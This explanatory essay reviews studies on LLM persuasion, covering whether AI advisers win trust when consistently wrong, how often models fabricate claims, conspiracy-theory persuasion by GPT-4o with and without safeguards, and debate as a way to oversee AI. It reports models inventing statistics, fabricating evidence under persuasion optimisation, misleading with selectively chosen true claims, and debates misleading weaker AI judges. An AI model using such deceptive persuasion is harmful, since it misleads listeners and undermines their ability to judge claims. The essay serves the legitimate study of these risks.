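People may not notice even when a model is wrong every time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five hard questions, on topics such as physics and probability, with an adviser. In the first four conversations, some participants had an AI adviser that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to trust the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the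 unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and the researchers found no clear difference between the two.

People seldom get feedback on whether the claims they hear in political conversations are true. Someone who hears that a new tax will raise £3 billion may wait years to find out, if they ever do. By then the conversation may hardly influence them. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would lose little if its claims were proved false a year after the vote.

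### What a false claim adds

When lies are unlikely to be detected, lying is safe, but it still has to offer some advantage over telling the truth. In the worked example, the false claim is worth more than the true one, but the political experiments show no sign that false claims have this advantage.

The 2026 study found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders, while the total number of claims explained 89%. If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have predicted the effect better than the total did. The comparison is rough because it uses 13 averages and the two counts overlap heavily. Errors by the automated fact-checker would also weaken the relationship for accurate claims but not for all claims.

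In the third study of *The levers of political persuasion*, by contrast, inaccurate claims were associated with almost no extra persuasion. The two experiments therefore disagree about whether a typical false claim persuades as much as a true one or much less, but neither suggests that it persuades more. If it doesn't persuade more, a persuader with plenty of good true claims would have no reason to lie, even if nobody ever caught it.

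However, the supply of true claims is limited. A model that tries to make 37 claims in a conversation will soon use up its best facts. It then has to choose between inventing a statistic, using its thirtieth-best fact, which may be dull or barely relevant, and making no claim. Falsehoods can therefore be useful as padding even if they are typically no more persuasive than truths. This would explain why the information prompt lowered accuracy most in the models that made the most claims.

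In the most direct test, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to fabricate information. This raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points but did not clearly change how persuasive it was. The researchers see this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion, not its cause.

But the test was too weak to measure how persuasive a false claim is. In a conversation with 20 claims, a difference of 2.51 percentage points is about half a false claim. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, replacing half a claim would add only about 0.15 points of persuasion, and the margin of error was about plus or minus 1 point. The result does show that telling a model to lie isn't an easy way to make it much more persuasive about ordinary political issues, but a model that was better at choosing its lies might still gain from them.

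### Arguing for and against the truth

In their first three studies, Costello and colleagues compared arguments for true and false conclusions using conspiracy theories, most of them false. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, and Study 2 used the standard version. Participants talked to the model for about five minutes.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions instead. In their main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3 on a partly different set of questions.

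The table shows how far each persuader moved people in the intended direction. The figures for conspiracy theories are points of belief on a 100-point scale, and the figures for the quizzes are changes in the percentage of correct answers, compared with people who worked alone.

| Experiment | Persuader | Arguing for the truth | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, Study 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 |
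| Conspiracy theories, Study 2 | GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Conspiracy theories, Study 3 | GPT-4o told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Quiz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Quiz | Paid humans | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Second quiz | DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 | 17.5 |

In Studies 1 and 2, the truth had no clear advantage. The effects of persuasion toward and away from the truth differed by 1.5 points in Study 1 and 1.0 points in Study 2, with opposite sides ahead in the two studies. Both 95% intervals exclude an advantage of more than about 4 points for either side. In Study 1, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments for the theories.

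In Study 1, large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the true case, which these averages don't show. Of those who heard arguments against a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The false case made many people slightly more open to a theory, while the true case led a smaller number to abandon one. If large changes matter most, the true case had an advantage.

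Claude and DeepSeek were better at informing people than at misleading them, once the quiz results are adjusted for how many answers could improve or get worse. The unadjusted results suggest the opposite because people working alone got 70% of the questions right in the first quiz, so only 30% of answers could improve, while 70% could get worse. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. For DeepSeek, the shares were about 34% and 23%.

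Neither way of counting is clearly right. People may answer some questions correctly because they know the answer, and such answers are hard to change. Jones and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using questions that only about 47% of people answered correctly in a preliminary test. They found that arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants had been very confident in their original answer.

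Prior knowledge also seems to help people notice over time that a model is misleading them. In the quizzes, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or roughly 14 points from the first question to the last. Its success in arguing for right answers showed no clear decline, and DeepSeek's results were similar. Participants agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer despite its arguments against it. People who resisted a human persuader in the same way showed no such loss of trust.

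That 12-point fall is a rough estimate of how much a model loses when it is caught lying. It may be too high, because the participants Claude failed to persuade were probably more sceptical to begin with. A model can also avoid much of this loss by lying only about subjects its listener doesn't know well.

### Requiring a model to be accurate

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the effect of arguing against one hardly changed. The instruction made the model roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories than in the first two studies.

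Part of the drop came from GPT-4o not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In the other conversations, it must have raised belief by about 7.8 points on average to produce the overall figure. Weaker arguments therefore account for a little over half of the drop, and conversations in which the model argued the other side or refused account for most of the rest.

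The freedom to lie added an estimated 4 points to the persuasive effect for a false conclusion (11.9 compared with 7.8), or about a third of the total. For a true conclusion it added about 2 points, which could be due to chance. This pattern would follow from the formal argument if true evidence is plentiful on one side and scarce on the other. The estimates are rough because the researchers recruited each study's participants separately and did not preregister Study 3. The instruction may also have made the model's tone more cautious, which would weaken its arguments even if every claim stayed the same.

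Costello's team also measured what happens when somebody exposes the lies. In Study 2, the second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims, lowered belief by 15.4 points and left it 3.2 points below where it had started. A propagandist who could choose between the lying model and the accurate one would then face this calculation, where *d* is the share of listeners who receive a correction:

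(1 − *d*) × 11.9 − *d* × 3.2 = 7.8

Lying would persuade more people than accuracy unless more than about 27% of listeners received a correction. For most falsehoods on the internet, the share of listeners who get a personal rebuttal is probably smaller. The calculation favors the accurate model because it assumes that nobody would correct a misleading argument built from true claims.

Such arguments were fairly effective. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 5.1 points in Study 3, and by 10.7 and 11.5 points in Studies 1 and 2. A model can mislead with sentences that would each pass a fact-check, for example by mentioning that governments have experimented with changing the weather and leaving out everything that separates those experiments from a secret programme to spray the population.

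The figures from Studies 1 and 2 are almost as high as the averages for all conversations, which seems to conflict with the estimate that freedom to lie was worth 4 points. The most accurate conversations may have been about the more plausible theories, which are easier to support with facts. The model was also free to choose its tone and evidence in those studies, even in conversations where it made mostly true claims.

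Accuracy rates don't detect deception that relies on true claims. A more capable persuader might find better true claims and use them to make a false conclusion convincing. Its accuracy rate would then improve while its listeners' beliefs became less accurate. Penalties for false statements would not prevent this. *Truth and Deception* separates the cost of lying from the cost of deceiving, and finds that a sender can be led to reveal everything, without unlimited losses, if the cost of deceiving is high enough and the rules tolerate some lying.

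### When somebody argues back

All these listeners faced the persuader alone. An opponent who knows the subject can point out a false claim before the listener accepts it, so the persuader is more likely to be caught and loses more when that happens. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed using debates between such opponents to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

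Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this by asking judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the models could read. In some trials, two copies of a model debated, each arguing for a different answer. In others, a single model acted as an adviser and argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% after a debate.

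The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model choose the best, much as the reward model did in the British experiments. They measured the effect with an AI judge, which chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as single advisers did, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already defend correct answers well, so optimisation helps them more when they defend wrong ones.

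Greater persuasive skill therefore helped the truth in the debates and harmed it in the political arguments. But the debates included a tool that marked which quotations really appeared in the story, and political arguments have no such tool. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could have invented a different story and the judge couldn't have known. The developers of the debating models had also trained them to be fairly honest.

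In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text and the quotation tool. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

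This supports the idea that an opponent helps, but the gain is less impressive than it looks. After the debate, people were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers. The debate group also had more room to improve, because it started below chance while the group with a single adviser started at about chance.

Results for AI judges were mixed. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak judge may be unable to tell which of two fluent arguments is better, so a debate can mislead it on questions it would have answered correctly on its own.

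Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the debates. When all the judges were copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often (25.8%) than from wrong to right (17.7%). The researchers think this could challenge the premise that lies are easier to refute than to tell. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. The same-model result may reflect how copies of a model conform to a majority more than how persuasive false arguments are, and the difference was not reliable in the three-judge panels once the researchers accounted for the judges' confidence.

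### The case for more truthful persuaders

Most political positions that people seriously defend have some true facts in their favour. A model that knows more and recalls it better can find more of these facts and choose one that answers a particular listener's objection, where a weaker model might make up a statistic. False claims have shown no advantage over true ones in political conversations, so a model with enough good facts would risk being caught lying and gain nothing from it. That risk could grow, because listeners can ask their own AI to check a claim in seconds and rival campaigns have an incentive to publish each other's mistakes. Even a persuader that cared only about winning would then have a reason to be accurate.

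More capable persuaders will make more accurate claims if three conditions hold. First, the supply of reliable facts has to grow at least as fast as the number of claims that models make. This did not happen with GPT-4.5 or the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, whose accuracy dropped sharply when they had to supply more information. Second, listeners have to use the checks available to them. Third, training must not reward guesses or impressive falsehoods, because a model can keep producing them even when accuracy would work better. Even if all three conditions hold, persuaders could still select accurate claims to support a false conclusion.

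### The case for more effective falsehoods

The average false claim in the British experiments is a poor guide to what a skilled liar could do, because many of those claims were probably mistakes and nobody had selected them for persuasiveness. A more capable model could invent a claim that fits the listener's worries exactly, sounds too ordinary to question and would take an hour to check. A true claim has to fit the facts as well, so the best invention should be at least as persuasive as the best fact. Strong optimisation for persuasion can lead models to invent such claims without being asked. When Wei and colleagues rewarded models for convincing a simulated juror, the models began to fabricate more evidence. A model from 2024 already seems to have gained about 4 points from being free to invent claims when it argued for false conclusions.

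This forecast holds only if the best false claim is more persuasive than the best true one, by more than the expected loss from being caught. No experiment has shown this for ordinary political issues. Models must also be able to predict what a particular listener will miss, listeners must stay alone with the persuader, and whoever trains or deploys the model must tolerate false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if audiences can't screen out inaccurate claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who train or deploy the model than on the audiences. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories show that a capable model can refuse to mislead, but someone who wants a less scrupulous persuader can choose another model.

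More capable persuaders could find true arguments for some tasks and better false ones for others. A campaign for lower speed limits has real accident figures to draw on, and a more capable model should find more of them. A model arguing that the Moon landings were staged will quickly run out of good evidence, however capable it is.

The models tested so far show no common trend in the truth advantage. In Study 2, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence and moved people 1 point further when arguing against conspiracy theories than when arguing for them. In Study 4, with the same permission, Gemini 3 Pro moved people 9 points further when arguing against the theories, but Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 moved them 2 and 6 points further when arguing for them. All three are newer and more capable than GPT-4o, so a general effect of capability should have shifted their truth advantage in the same direction.
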